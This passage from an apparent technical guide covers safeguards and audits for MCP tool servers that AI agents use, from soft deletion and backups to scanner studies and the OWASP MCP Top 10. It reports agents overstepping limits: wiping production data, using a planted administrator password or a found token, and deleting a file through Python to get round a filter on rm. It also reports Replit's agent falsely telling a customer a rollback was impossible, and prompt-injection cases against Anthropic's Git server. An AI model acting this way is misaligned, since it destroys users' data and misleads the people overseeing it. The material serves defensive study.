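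One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. It took the changes for normal behaviour in the other 3, but they were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched Claude Code's success rate (99% against 98%) and prompted the user less often (0.4 times per task against 0.9).

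The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the changes easy to spot. In the 3 missed cases, protecting the user's files also depends on a final human review, although one list of changed files is easier to read than hundreds of commands.

YoloFS offers less protection when the agent acts through tool servers. It runs each of the agent's commands inside its own view of the disk, so a local server that the host starts separately would presumably write to the real files. It does not cover deletions on a remote service. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) proposes a similar design for tool calls in general. The system makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions, such as emails, until it has checked the whole sequence of calls.

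### Leaving the tool out

A caller who guesses the name of a tool hidden from the tool list can still use it, but removing the tool from the server prevents this. Anthropic used this remedy on its Git server, whose `git_add` tool could expose a user's SSH key.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes a different set of flaws in that server. Its `git_init` tool, which turns a folder into a Git repository, accepted any folder on the machine. A planted instruction could make the model convert a private folder, and the server's other tools could then read or delete its files. If the agent also had a tool for writing files, an attacker could run code.

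Cyata, a security company, reported the problem on 24 June 2025. Anthropic marked the report as merely informative the next day, reopened it in July after Cyata sent further findings, and accepted it in September. It then removed `git_init` because the server is meant to work only on existing repositories, according to *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. NVD lists version 2025.9.25 as the first safe one for this flaw. Techzine dates the patches to 17 December, and Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18, probably because it had reported three flaws and the other fixes came later.

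Anthropic could have kept the `git_init` tool and checked the folder, but the check could have had bugs. Removing the tool did not fix `git_diff`, which passed text from the model to Git unchecked and so let an attacker overwrite files. Users need `git_diff`, so Anthropic had to repair it. An agent with a command line can also still run `git init` itself.

Users can also leave tools out. GitHub (2025) lets them name the tools its server should offer and hides the rest. Its read-only mode hides every tool that makes changes.

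The protection from a read-only mode depends on where it is enforced. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a program that turns questions into database queries. It opens its PostgreSQL connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects any `DELETE` or `DROP` the model writes. The paper calls this a hard boundary, which is a little strong, since PostgreSQL has ordinary commands for leaving read-only mode. Those commands can't give write access to an account that lacks write permission. Neither safeguard stops the model from reading private data and passing it on.

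### Narrow tools in place of `execute_sql`

A car rental company's agent needs to cancel bookings, not to run any database command it can compose. Its server could offer `cancel_booking`, which takes a booking number. The server's author writes the database command in advance, and the server sends the number separately, so the database can't mistake it for a command. (Apache Doris's server skipped that precaution with `db_name`.)

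The usual alternative is to keep `execute_sql` and restrict the database account. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much this helps. They gave small open-weight models tasks with hidden traps on nine database systems. One prompt asked the agent to clean up "staging", the test copy, on a system that also held production data.

The restricted accounts could not drop tables, but on most systems they could still delete rows, because applications need to. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the restriction left the loss of original rows almost unchanged. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions requested by an instruction planted in the data. The team made this comparison after seeing the first results, and larger models might make fewer mistakes. But an account that is allowed to delete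 one booking can usually delete them all, whichever model is using it.

A narrow tool prevents that in a single call, but not across 500 calls, so the server also needs an hourly limit on how many records each caller can delete.

Restricting the account also had a side effect. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents read and used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table, mostly after a database request was denied. The PocketOS agent used the token it found in much the same way.

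### Preview, then commit

A preview that the model can approve is not confirmation, but it can still prevent one kind of accident, in which the call that runs differs from the call that someone checked. For `reset_workspace` it could work like this:

1. The model asks for a reset of "Personal". The server deletes nothing, returns a list of the notes and a single-use code, and stores the caller, the workspace and the state of the notes.
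2. The model, or a person, looks at the list.
3. The second call contains only the code. The server looks up what it stored and refuses if the code has expired, the caller is different or the notes have changed.

The second call doesn't name a workspace, so the model can't switch to another one. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle to human approval by tying each approval to the exact arguments the person saw.

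*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied what the server should compare. In the test, agents proposed changes to computer systems while another program altered the same data. When the model had to repeat the version number it had seen, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions. Some models wrote a different number, which happened to match the new version. When the software kept the number itself, no unsafe changes got through.

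Checking version numbers is crude, though. In scripted tests on a real database, it also blocked 80% of the cases in which the other program's change was harmless. Checking only the conditions that mattered blocked none of those cases and stopped every unsafe change that the conditions covered, but it let through all five hazards that they didn't cover.

The server must also perform the check and the deletion in a single step. When Zheng and colleagues changed the data between the two, a separate check worked no better than no check, and 45.5% of the decisions led to unsafe writes.

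Prisma's new version has a related safeguard. Madden explains that each database carries a record of the structure it should have, and that a planned change will not run on a database with a different record. This would stop a change from running on production because of a mistaken settings file, but presumably not if the test and production databases have the same structure.

An agent that has misunderstood its task can still read the preview, find what it expected and commit.

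### Soft deletion

With soft deletion, a service marks data as deleted and erases it only after a delay. The service doesn't have to recognise a mistake when it happens, because someone can reverse the deletion before the delay ends. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's new 48-hour delay for deletions made through its API also applies to a volume's backups.

In an earlier description of Railway's deletion code, Abdelwahab wrote that it deleted a volume immediately if the request didn't ask for a delay or lacked certain details, such as the user. An incomplete request therefore led to the more dangerous behaviour. A safer design makes the delay automatic and requires a separate permission to skip it.

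Soft deletion protects only what the service itself deletes. In May 2026 a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a command inside the database destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. The customer had expected the same rescue that PocketOS got, but was told that Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a volume. Here the volume was intact and only its contents were lost. The customer began rebuilding the data from the database's own log of changes.

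Overwriting is another gap. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, writes did harm more often than deletions. A service can undo an overwrite only if it keeps old versions. Somebody also has to notice the loss in time, and a 48-hour recovery window that opens on a Friday evening closes before Monday.

### Backups that the agent's credential cannot reach

Kaya and colleagues also applied 22 typical mistakes by script, with no model involved, to four database systems. The minimum backup that each system's documentation describes undid every loss of the data they were tracking. (On two systems, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created survived the restore.)

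A copy kept next to the original gives much weaker protection. Of the 392 trials with live agents that ended in a loss, 215 lost only a backup copy of the orders table, stored in the same database. One task was to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list didn't mention the copy, so an agent could reasonably read the task as an order to delete the backup.

In three well-known incidents, the data was recoverable from a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Replit could roll back the database its agent had deleted, although the agent had told the customer that this was impossible. Amazon's support staff still had a snapshot of Grigorev's database after the agent had deleted the ones in the account. Railway had disaster backups of PocketOS's data. None of these customers had arranged for these copies, so relying on them is a poor plan. A customer can instead store backups in a separate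 account and deny the database's credentials permission to delete or overwrite them.

A backup restores the past, so it loses whatever changed since the last copy.

### Separate test and production systems

An agent that works on a test system can destroy only test data, provided that the system is really separate from production. In Kaya and colleagues' setup for Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, test and production data were in two numbered sections of one server. Every connection starts in section 0, which held the production data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in data loss, a command meant to empty the test section emptied production instead. Another 15 involved a command that empties every section.

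Two servers, each with its own credential, would have prevented these losses. Railway lets customers separate environments and issue a token that works in only one of them. That protects production only if the agent cannot reach a broader token.

### Rules that code enforces

A policy engine can apply fixed rules that don't rely on labels, such as "never call `reset_workspace`" or "at most ten deletions an hour". A planted sentence may change which calls the model attempts, but it can't change the rules.

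*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compares systems that run every tool call with systems that check each call first. Without a check, agents made 57 writes beyond what their tasks required. In separate runs, a list of permitted actions blocked all 98 such attempts. Each list came from a known correct solution, which a real deployment doesn't have, so the result shows that enforcement works but not that good rules are easy to write.

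People often set permission rules that leave the decision to a later prompt. In Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. They blocked fewer of these actions than people who judged every action separately.

Yan also built a proxy that applies such rules to MCP tools, using a language model to sort the tools into categories. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, because the model had miscategorized them. For a small server, a person can avoid this by listing the forbidden tools by name.

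Rules that search a command's text are even weaker. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a filter blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but the agent deletes the same file through Python.

Anthropic's automated check uses a model rather than a fixed rule to judge each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, far more than the testers themselves blocked. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

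### Invalid commands and harmful commands

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) describes a checker that inspects a shell command before it runs. It checks that the command is well formed, that the program exists and that the program accepts the options given. In a test on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 deliberately broken by Althoubi, the checker caught 95.8% of the broken ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the check on options, because the checker's list of a program's options was sometimes incomplete. The other two checks made no false alarms but caught only half the errors.

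An invalid command is one that the computer can't carry out as written. A misspelt option, for example, usually produces an error message and leaves the files alone. A command has to be valid to do damage, and `rm -rf` followed by the path of the wrong folder passes all three checks. The 95.8% therefore doesn't measure how many harmful commands the checker would stop. Althoubi states that the checker doesn't judge whether an action is a good idea and that it assumes there is no attacker.

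Another of Althoubi's experiments tested edits that identify the lines to replace by number, as coding agents sometimes do. After the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits silently changed the wrong text. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed with an error if it wasn't there, as long as the software required an exact match.

### The notes server and PocketOS

`delete_note` already selects a note by its identifier. Deleting "the third note in the list" would have the same weakness as editing by line number. The author should make `delete_note` move notes to a bin for a period such as 30 days, limit the number of deletions per hour, and let users empty the bin only on the notes service's own website. If the service can issue a key that can move notes but not erase them, the server should use it.

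`reset_workspace` should be removed, as `git_init` was. If some users insist on keeping it, the server can require a preview and a commit, move the notes to the same bin, and rely on a nightly copy stored under another account. A mistaken reset would then amount to 212 recoverable deletions.

Most of these measures would not have helped PocketOS.

| Safeguard | Would it have changed the outcome? |
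|---|---|
| No delete tool, a read-only mode or narrower tools on a server | No, because the agent bypassed tool servers |
| Preview and commit in Railway's API | Perhaps, if the preview had named the production volume, but the agent could have sent the second request too |
| Soft deletion in the API | Yes; Crane could have reversed the deletion that day |
| A recent backup under another credential | Yes; Crane would have lost hours or days of records at most, not three months' worth |
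| A separate test environment | Only if the agent could not reach a token for production |
| A rule outside the model | Only if it covered web requests from the command line |
| Althoubi's checker | No, because the command was valid |

YoloFS could not have restored the volume, but it might have interrupted the agent earlier. By default, it asks for permission before a command reads files in the user's home directory that are outside the project. If the file with the token was there, YoloFS would have denied access with nobody there to answer.

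## What an audit of a tool server can show

The changes proposed for the notes server protect only people who run a version that includes them. A notes server's entry in the official registry doesn't show whether a schema contains a key or whether `reset_workspace` runs without asking for confirmation. To find out, users or somebody they trust must audit the server. Four kinds of audit are common, and they reveal different things.

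| Kind of audit | What the auditor observes | What it would find on the original notes server | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan of source code | The text of the files, without running them | The key, if one of the patterns matches it | A key that the code copies into a schema at start-up |
| Review of tool definitions | What the server returns to `tools/list` | The key in each default and example, the missing labels, the vague "Resets the workspace" | Whether a deletion is permanent |
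| Live test | The server's answers to particular calls, and their effects | A reset that empties the workspace at once | Faults in calls that the tester didn't make |
| Comparison over time | Differences between two versions or two dates | A key that the author has just added | Faults that were there all along |

Many ready-made scanners look mainly for signs of malice. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, describes Cisco's MCP Scanner as searching for poisoned tool metadata, prompt injection and tools with too many privileges. MCP-Shield looks for hidden instructions and covert ways of sending data out. The author of the notes server is careless, not malicious, so a clean result from such a scanner would be weak evidence that the server is safe to connect.

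### Kraishan's census of the registry

Kraishan's census, published in September 2026, is a pattern scan with a measured error rate for each kind of finding. Of the 21,643 servers in the official registry, 17,190 named a GitHub repository that the program could look up, and it obtained code for 14,353. Kraishan excluded the rest from every percentage instead of counting them as clean. The program took up to 40 files from each repository, starting with the code that handles tool calls, and skipped tests and demonstrations.

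The scanner searched these files for 31 text patterns in eight classes. It ignored comments and other harmless matches, such as the names of environment variables. It produced 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers (15.2%), and 1,599 servers (11.1%) had at least one finding in a class that Kraishan rates high-severity.

To measure precision, the share of findings that were real, Kraishan drew 42 findings from each class that had any, at most one per server, and judged them by hand against written rules, counting undecidable cases as false alarms. These 294 findings and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing make up the census's 414 labelled rows.

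| Class | Real findings out of 42 | Precision | Servers flagged | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 30 | 0.71 | 1,373 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 0.93 | 425 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing web requests | 30 | 0.71 | 191 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 152 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | 10 | 0.24 | 127 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
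| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 | 99 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 33 | 0.79 | 98 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | none to check | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Matching patterns against single lines of code has high precision when one line is enough to identify the flaw. For example, a dependency without a fixed version looks much the same in every project. Command injection depends on whether a caller's text reaches the operating system's command line, and single-line patterns can't trace that path.

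The class closest to the credential risk is insecure handling of secrets. The scanner flagged 99 of 14,353 servers, which is 0.69%. Since 16 of the 42 findings checked were real, the precision is 0.38, and the correction is a multiplication:

0.69% × 0.38 = 0.26%

That is about 38 servers. With only 42 findings checked, the plausible range is 0.17% to 0.37%. Some of the real findings appeared to be working credentials, which Kraishan reported privately to GitHub and the companies that had issued them.

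The corrected figure is probably too low. Kraishan measured precision on single findings but applied it to whole servers, and a server with several findings has a more than 38% chance of having at least one real problem. The correction also removes false alarms but doesn't add the problems that the scanner missed. Yan and colleagues flagged hardcoded secrets on 2.7% of the servers in their own sample.

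The scanner in Kraishan's census may have missed real problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as its total findings. Kraishan considers misses rare because only 2 of the 120 unflagged files checked (1.7%) contained a real problem, but the census covered 248,817 files. The estimate of 4,000 assumes that the 120 were a fair sample, and it is not firm because it rests on two cases. The plausible range for the miss rate runs from 0.5% to 5.9%. Both misses were cases of token passthrough, a class in which the scanner flagged only 98 servers, so the corrected figure of 0.54% for that class could be far too low.

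The corrected shares of the high-severity classes add up to roughly 7.6%, down from 11.1%. Nearly all of this is network exposure, meaning code that accepts connections from any network, lets any website call the server or switches authentication off. Kraishan blames the defaults in common templates and frameworks more than attackers.

The scanner found no tool poisoning, so overt cases affect at most about 0.03% of servers. The scanner's patterns would have missed disguised instructions.

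None of the eight classes covers destructive tools, so a server can pass this scan even if its `reset_workspace` tool runs without asking for confirmation or making a backup.

### Changes that the registry does not record

The registry keeps each published version's description, packages and remote addresses, so Kraishan could compare them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed at least one of the three. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning a description or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these servers had rewritten their descriptions, which can be harmless, such as when correcting a typo.

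The more worrying cases are the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan assumes most were routine migrations, but the same record would also fit a rug pull, in which a server turns malicious after users have come to trust it, or a takeover by a stranger. Neither the registry nor an MCP host can distinguish these cases, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

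The registry does not record tool definitions in any version. If the notes server's author added a key to a schema, or a fourth tool that deletes accounts, the registry's history would not show the change. According to *MCP-38*, hosts don't alert the user to a changed definition either.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) is less alarming about the same registry. Bharti runs a scanner that judges servers by their registry descriptions, and saved copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough copies to compare, 75.2% had no change to any part of their entry, and about 12% of entries changed within 30 days.

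The two results are compatible. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers that have published only one version, which are the majority. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of the whole registry, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data, although Bharti covered a shorter period and counted changes to any field.

Kraishan also reports that the median server that changed did so on the day it was first published, and concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed. Bharti's data suggest instead that publishers correct their entries early, so an older server's entry is less likely to change after installation. Among the 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Bharti never saw the tool lists either, so the data don't show whether the tools also change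 less often.

Silent changes may be a warning sign that is easy to check for. In Kraishan's data, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan attributes this to careless projects, which tend to have both, and the data can't show that one causes the other.

### Popularity as a sign of safety

Users who can't read code often judge a project by its GitHub stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings (0.008, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when servers were sorted by stars into ten equal groups, the most popular group had the smallest share with a high-severity finding, at 7.5%.

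The second-lowest group had the largest share, 18.6%, but popularity can't explain why it differs from the lowest group. In the census, 7,156 servers had no stars, enough to fill at least the lowest three groups, so the servers in both groups had none. This rules out Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second group have enough visibility to attract users but too little to attract reviewers.

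Stars are a slightly useful signal once size and age are taken into account. In Kraishan's model, a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of a high-severity finding compared with an unstarred server of the same size and age. But popular servers tend to have more code, and more code means more findings, partly because the patterns have more text to match. The model explains little of the variation, and neither a recent update nor a declared licence had any reliable effect.

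### Why three studies disagree

Two other large studies report figures that seem to contradict the census.

| | Li and Gao | Kraishan | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | June–July 2025 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Population | 67,057 entries in six registries | 21,643 entries in the official registry | 640 servers running on the public internet |
| Servers tested | Those in four registries whose tools the program could extract | 14,353 | 414 |
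| Method | Code analysis of each tool | Text patterns | Calls to the running server |
| Main result | 833 vulnerable servers | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% corrected | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Findings that held up | 37 of 41 checked | 165 of 294 checked | 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand |

Padilla found no OAuth on 380 of 414 servers. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or fixed token. In the largest of Padilla's four scans, only 23% of servers let callers use tools without a credential.

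The way Padilla chose the servers also raises the 91.8% figure. The program connected to each candidate without a credential and excluded those that returned an authentication error. Servers that require an OAuth token on every request were therefore never tested. Zhou and colleagues, whose sample included servers that require a login, found OAuth on 30.5% of 7,973 remote servers.

Kraishan's 9.57% figure for unauthenticated exposure is a share of all servers with readable code, including local ones that strangers can't reach. It is based on the code, not on how the server is run, so it can include a server that has authentication switched off in the code but sits behind a login page, and miss one whose code is sound but which was deployed badly.

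In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao looked mainly for tools that pass a caller's input into a dangerous operation, such as running it as code. Their scanning program also had rules for hardcoded secrets, so the 833 may include some leaked keys. The 833 are about 2.7% of what the program scanned. It covered only four of the six registries, and the rates that Li and Gao give for each imply a base of about 31,000. Dividing by the full 67,057 gives 1.2%, which is too low. The registries overlap, so one project can count more than once.

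Li and Gao's program had a precision of 90%, compared with the 17% that Kraishan measured for command injection. It first located each tool's code and then checked whether the suspicious operation was inside it, while Kraishan's patterns matched lines wherever they occurred. Li and Gao also used a different standard, counting a finding as real if a tool's input reached the operation unchecked. All 41 of the servers they inspected came from a single registry. Kraishan warns that differences between published figures may come from the detectors as much as from the servers.

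Running the server can remove the remaining false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that traces untrusted input through the code and then checks at runtime whether the suspected attack works. The program raised no false alarms on a set of harmless servers, while an earlier scanner in the comparison often mistook ordinary abilities, such as reading files, for signs of compromise. VIPER-MCP still missed kinds of flaw it did not model, including SQL injection, in which a caller inserts database commands into a query.

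The results of a live test go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 were gone three days later. Some may have moved to another address and kept the same flaw.

### Listing the tools and searching them for secrets

The studies describe populations of servers, but a person about to connect one server needs to know about that server. The following audit checks the original notes server for the two risks and describes what the repaired version should do. The auditor needs a spare account with the notes service, a few disposable notes, a sandbox to run the server in and a small program to send it MCP messages. Most steps need no model, because an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, as PortSwigger's lesson *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains. Testing someone else's remote server requires the owner's permission.

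The auditor first sends `tools/list` and saves the complete response, because the README and source code may describe a different version from the one running. If the server varies its list by token, the auditor should request the list with each kind of token, then use each token to call the tools missing from its list. For the notes server, that means calling `delete_note` with a token that grants only `notes:read`.

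The auditor next searches the saved answer for secrets. The search has to cover every field, including defaults, examples and lists of permitted values. On the original notes server, the key appears six times, twice in each of three definitions. An auditor can search for the key's exact value if they know it, and otherwise has to rely on known key formats and suspicious argument names such as `api_key` or `token`. With only three tools, reading the whole answer is easier than searching it.

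Finally, the auditor calls each tool in ordinary ways and searches the results for data the tool shouldn't return. For example, `search_notes` should return notes, not the address and headers of the request that fetched them.

### Planting a decoy credential

The auditor can use a decoy key to find out where a key ends up during normal use, which a search of a few results can't show. The decoy works only for the spare account and contains a distinctive string. Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills used marked keys in the same way.

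The repaired server takes its key from `NOTES_API_KEY`, so the auditor puts the decoy there. On the original server, the auditor has to replace the key in the code. The auditor then connects a host and uses every tool, including with a note that doesn't exist, with a badly formed argument, and while the notes service isn't responding. A second run with an invalid decoy forces a login error, at which point a carelessly written program is likely to print the whole request. The MCP Security Standard's *MCP-LOG-02 — Secret Redaction in Logs*, a draft community standard, includes a similar test that causes an error in a call carrying a key and then checks that the key isn't in the logs.

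The auditor then searches for the distinctive string everywhere a copy might be. Microsoft's *MCP01* adds two places that are easy to forget, the agent's long-term memory and its vector store. A vector store is a database of text from which the agent retrieves passages that seem relevant.

| Place | Expected on the repaired server? | What a copy there would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Host's configuration file and the server's environment | Yes | The key is as safe as the user's account |
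| Requests to the notes service | Yes | The server is logging in |
| Tool list, results and error messages | No | The model can read the key |
| Host's transcripts and logs | No | So can anyone who can open those files |
| Server's own log | No | Other programs may read it, including an agent with file access |
| Agent's memory or vector store | No | The key may return in a later conversation |
| Requests to any other address | No | The server is passing the key to a third party |

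Before trusting an empty result, the auditor should paste the decoy key into a chat and confirm that the search finds it in the transcript. The search also has to cover encoded forms, because a program may write the key in base64 or URL-encode it. On the original server, the decoy key will appear in the tool list, and from there in the model's context and probably in the host's logs.

An empty result covers only the calls that the auditor made, so the audit would miss a log line that runs once a month. If the notes service records when each key was last used, the auditor can leave the decoy in place and watch for logins that the server didn't make.

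### Finding the destructive tools

For each tool, the auditor checks whether any possible call would be destructive. Yao's team found that an automatic search misses most destructive tools, so checking every tool by hand is safer when auditing a single server.

A test on the spare account gives more reliable answers. The auditor copies the workspace, calls the tool, and compares the workspace with the copy. The test includes `search_notes`, which should change nothing but might mark notes as read or delete expired ones. After calling `delete_note`, the auditor tries to recover the note by any means an ordinary user has. If that fails, the deletion is permanent for practical purposes, even though the notes service may keep its own backups. The auditor tests `reset_workspace` the same way, with several notes in the workspace.

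The server's key needs a separate test, in which the auditor uses it to send a deletion request directly to the notes service. If the request succeeds, the key permits deletion even if the server offers only a search tool, and a flaw in the server's code could allow notes to be deleted. The request succeeds with the original notes server's key because all three tools share it.

### Tracing the confirmation path

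The auditor has now identified two destructive tools and needs to know who, if anyone, approves calls to them. This takes two tests, because either the server or the host may request approval.

In the first test, the auditor's program calls the server directly, without a host. It sends a `delete_note` call for a disposable note. The original server deletes the note immediately, so any confirmation has to come from the host. When the program calls `reset_workspace` on the version that uses elicitation, the server should return a question and delete nothing. The auditor then tries every response a user could give: accepting with the box ticked, accepting without ticking it, declining, and closing the question. Only accepting with the box ticked should delete the notes.

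The second test uses the host that people will run, with its default settings. The auditor asks the agent to delete a note and watches for a confirmation prompt. If one appears, the auditor records whether the host or the server produced it and whether it identifies the note, then declines and checks that the note is still there. If no prompt appears and the note survives, the host may not have protected it. The model may have decided against the call, as one model in Yao's tests always did when the instruction came from a planted note. The host's log will show whether it sent a `tools/call` request.

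A result from one host doesn't carry over to another. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosts and found that five did not check tool definitions for malicious content before passing them to the model. In Claude Desktop and Cline, the approval prompts contained every argument, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. An auditor should therefore include a call with a long argument and check what is visible without scrolling.

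The auditor then repeats the reset with the test program acting as a host that can't relay questions, which only requires it not to declare support for elicitation. The server may refuse, delete the notes or return text that asks the model to confirm. In the last case, the auditor sends the confirmation as a model would and checks whether the notes disappear. Most of the open-source hosts that Yao's team examined can't relay questions by default, so this may be the result that matters to most users.

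### Pinning the version and repeating the audit

An audit covers the version the auditor tested. Li and Gao note that the common launch command `npx`, when used with the tag `latest`, fetches the newest version of a server every time it runs. A user with that setting may run code the auditor never tested the day after the audit.

Pinning a server means fixing which code it runs. For a local server, the user names an exact version in the configuration file and records the package's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes. A link to a GitHub repository does not pin the server. Li and Gao found 516 registry entries whose links pointed to GitHub account names that their owners had deleted or given up. Anyone could register one of these names and put another server at the old address.

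A remote server runs on someone else's machine, so the user can't fix its code. Kraishan recommends that hosts remember the address they first connected to and warn the user if it changes. The auditor can also take a fingerprint of the tool definitions, local or remote:

```python
tools = sorted(all_tools, key=lambda tool: tool["name"])
text = json.dumps(tools, sort_keys=True)
fingerprint = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
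```

Here `all_tools` holds every definition the server returned. Sorting them keeps their order from affecting the fingerprint. If the author later rewrites a description or adds a default key, the fingerprint changes and the auditor knows to look again.

A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the versions of 16 published servers and sent the same requests to their 59 tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses beyond normal variation. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content, and one recommended pages of Amazon's documentation. The other three changed because the servers' development kit accepted a wide range of versions of another library, and a reinstallation brought in a newer version with differently worded error messages. The team found no sign of malice. The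 reinstallation cases show that the versions of everything a server depends on need to be fixed along with the server's own version.

The same study tests a remedy that suits the harmless tools. At the first audit, the auditor records a tool's responses to many valid requests. Later, the auditor repeats a random selection of them and compares the answers. If a change affects a share φ of the possible requests, m random requests will reveal it with probability

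1 − (1 − φ)^m

provided that the tool normally gives identical answers to identical requests. For a change that affects one request in twenty, 32 requests catch it about 81% of the time and 64 about 96%.

In a trial with an agent, a substituted tool gave wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without this check and in 9 with it. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose recorded requests never triggered the change, so repeating those requests more often would not have helped. A server that returned the right notes and secretly copied them elsewhere would also pass. The check is poorly suited to `delete_note`, which an auditor can safely repeat only in a test workspace.

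Pinning keeps old flaws as well as old behaviour. A user who had pinned an early version of Anthropic's Git server would still have `git_init`. When a maintainer announces a security fix, the user should update the pin and repeat the audit on the new version.

Bharti compared ways for people who audit many servers to choose which ones to recheck. Rechecking the 5% that had changed most often in the past caught only about 20% of the already-known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had changed their descriptions before. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its fingerprint changes and regularly sweeping all servers. Someone with ten servers can compare all ten fingerprints every day.

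The date and fingerprint belong in the audit's record. Bharti examined 18,543 published verdicts from the scanner and found that 747 (4%) concerned descriptions that the publisher had since replaced. About half of these descriptions were already out of date when the scanner checked them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry.

### The OWASP MCP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, is preparing a similar list for MCP, the *MCP Top 10*. It is in beta and open to feedback before the final release. Auditors and vendors already use its categories, so it helps to know which parts of the audit they cover.

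| Part of the audit | Closest OWASP categories |
|---|---|
| Calling hidden tools with a narrow token | MCP02, privilege escalation via scope creep; MCP07, insufficient authentication and authorization |
| Searching for secrets and planting a decoy | MCP01, token mismanagement and secret exposure; MCP10, context injection and over-sharing |
| Finding the destructive tools | None |
| Tracing the confirmation path | None |
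| Pinning and comparing versions | MCP03, tool poisoning; MCP04, supply chain attacks and dependency tampering |

MCP01, the first risk in the list, covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens and secrets in model memory or logs. It is harder to satisfy than some other categories. Microsoft rates its own agent-security toolkit as only partly covering MCP01 but fully covering the next three.

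None of the ten categories is about destructive tools or missing confirmation. The nearest is MCP02, which mentions unintended actions such as changes to a repository, but attributes them to permissions that have grown too broad. MCP06 covers prompt injection, which can trigger a deletion. Neither describes an agent that has exactly the permissions it needs and empties the wrong workspace by mistake. An auditor who worked only from these categories could pass a notes server whose reset tool runs without confirmation.

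Two categories can also conflict. MCP08 calls for detailed logs of tool calls, while MCP01 warns about credentials in logs. On the original notes server, logging every argument would satisfy MCP08 but could violate MCP01, because the model may write the key into its calls. Once the key is no longer an argument, the server can log every call in full without storing the key.

The same category code can mean different things in different reports. Padilla uses OWASP's labels, MCP01 to MCP10, for Padilla's own list, which OWASP has not endorsed. In that list, MCP01 is tool poisoning and MCP07 is the exposure of sensitive data. A finding labelled MCP07 therefore means a leaked token in Padilla's results but a missing login check in an audit that follows OWASP.
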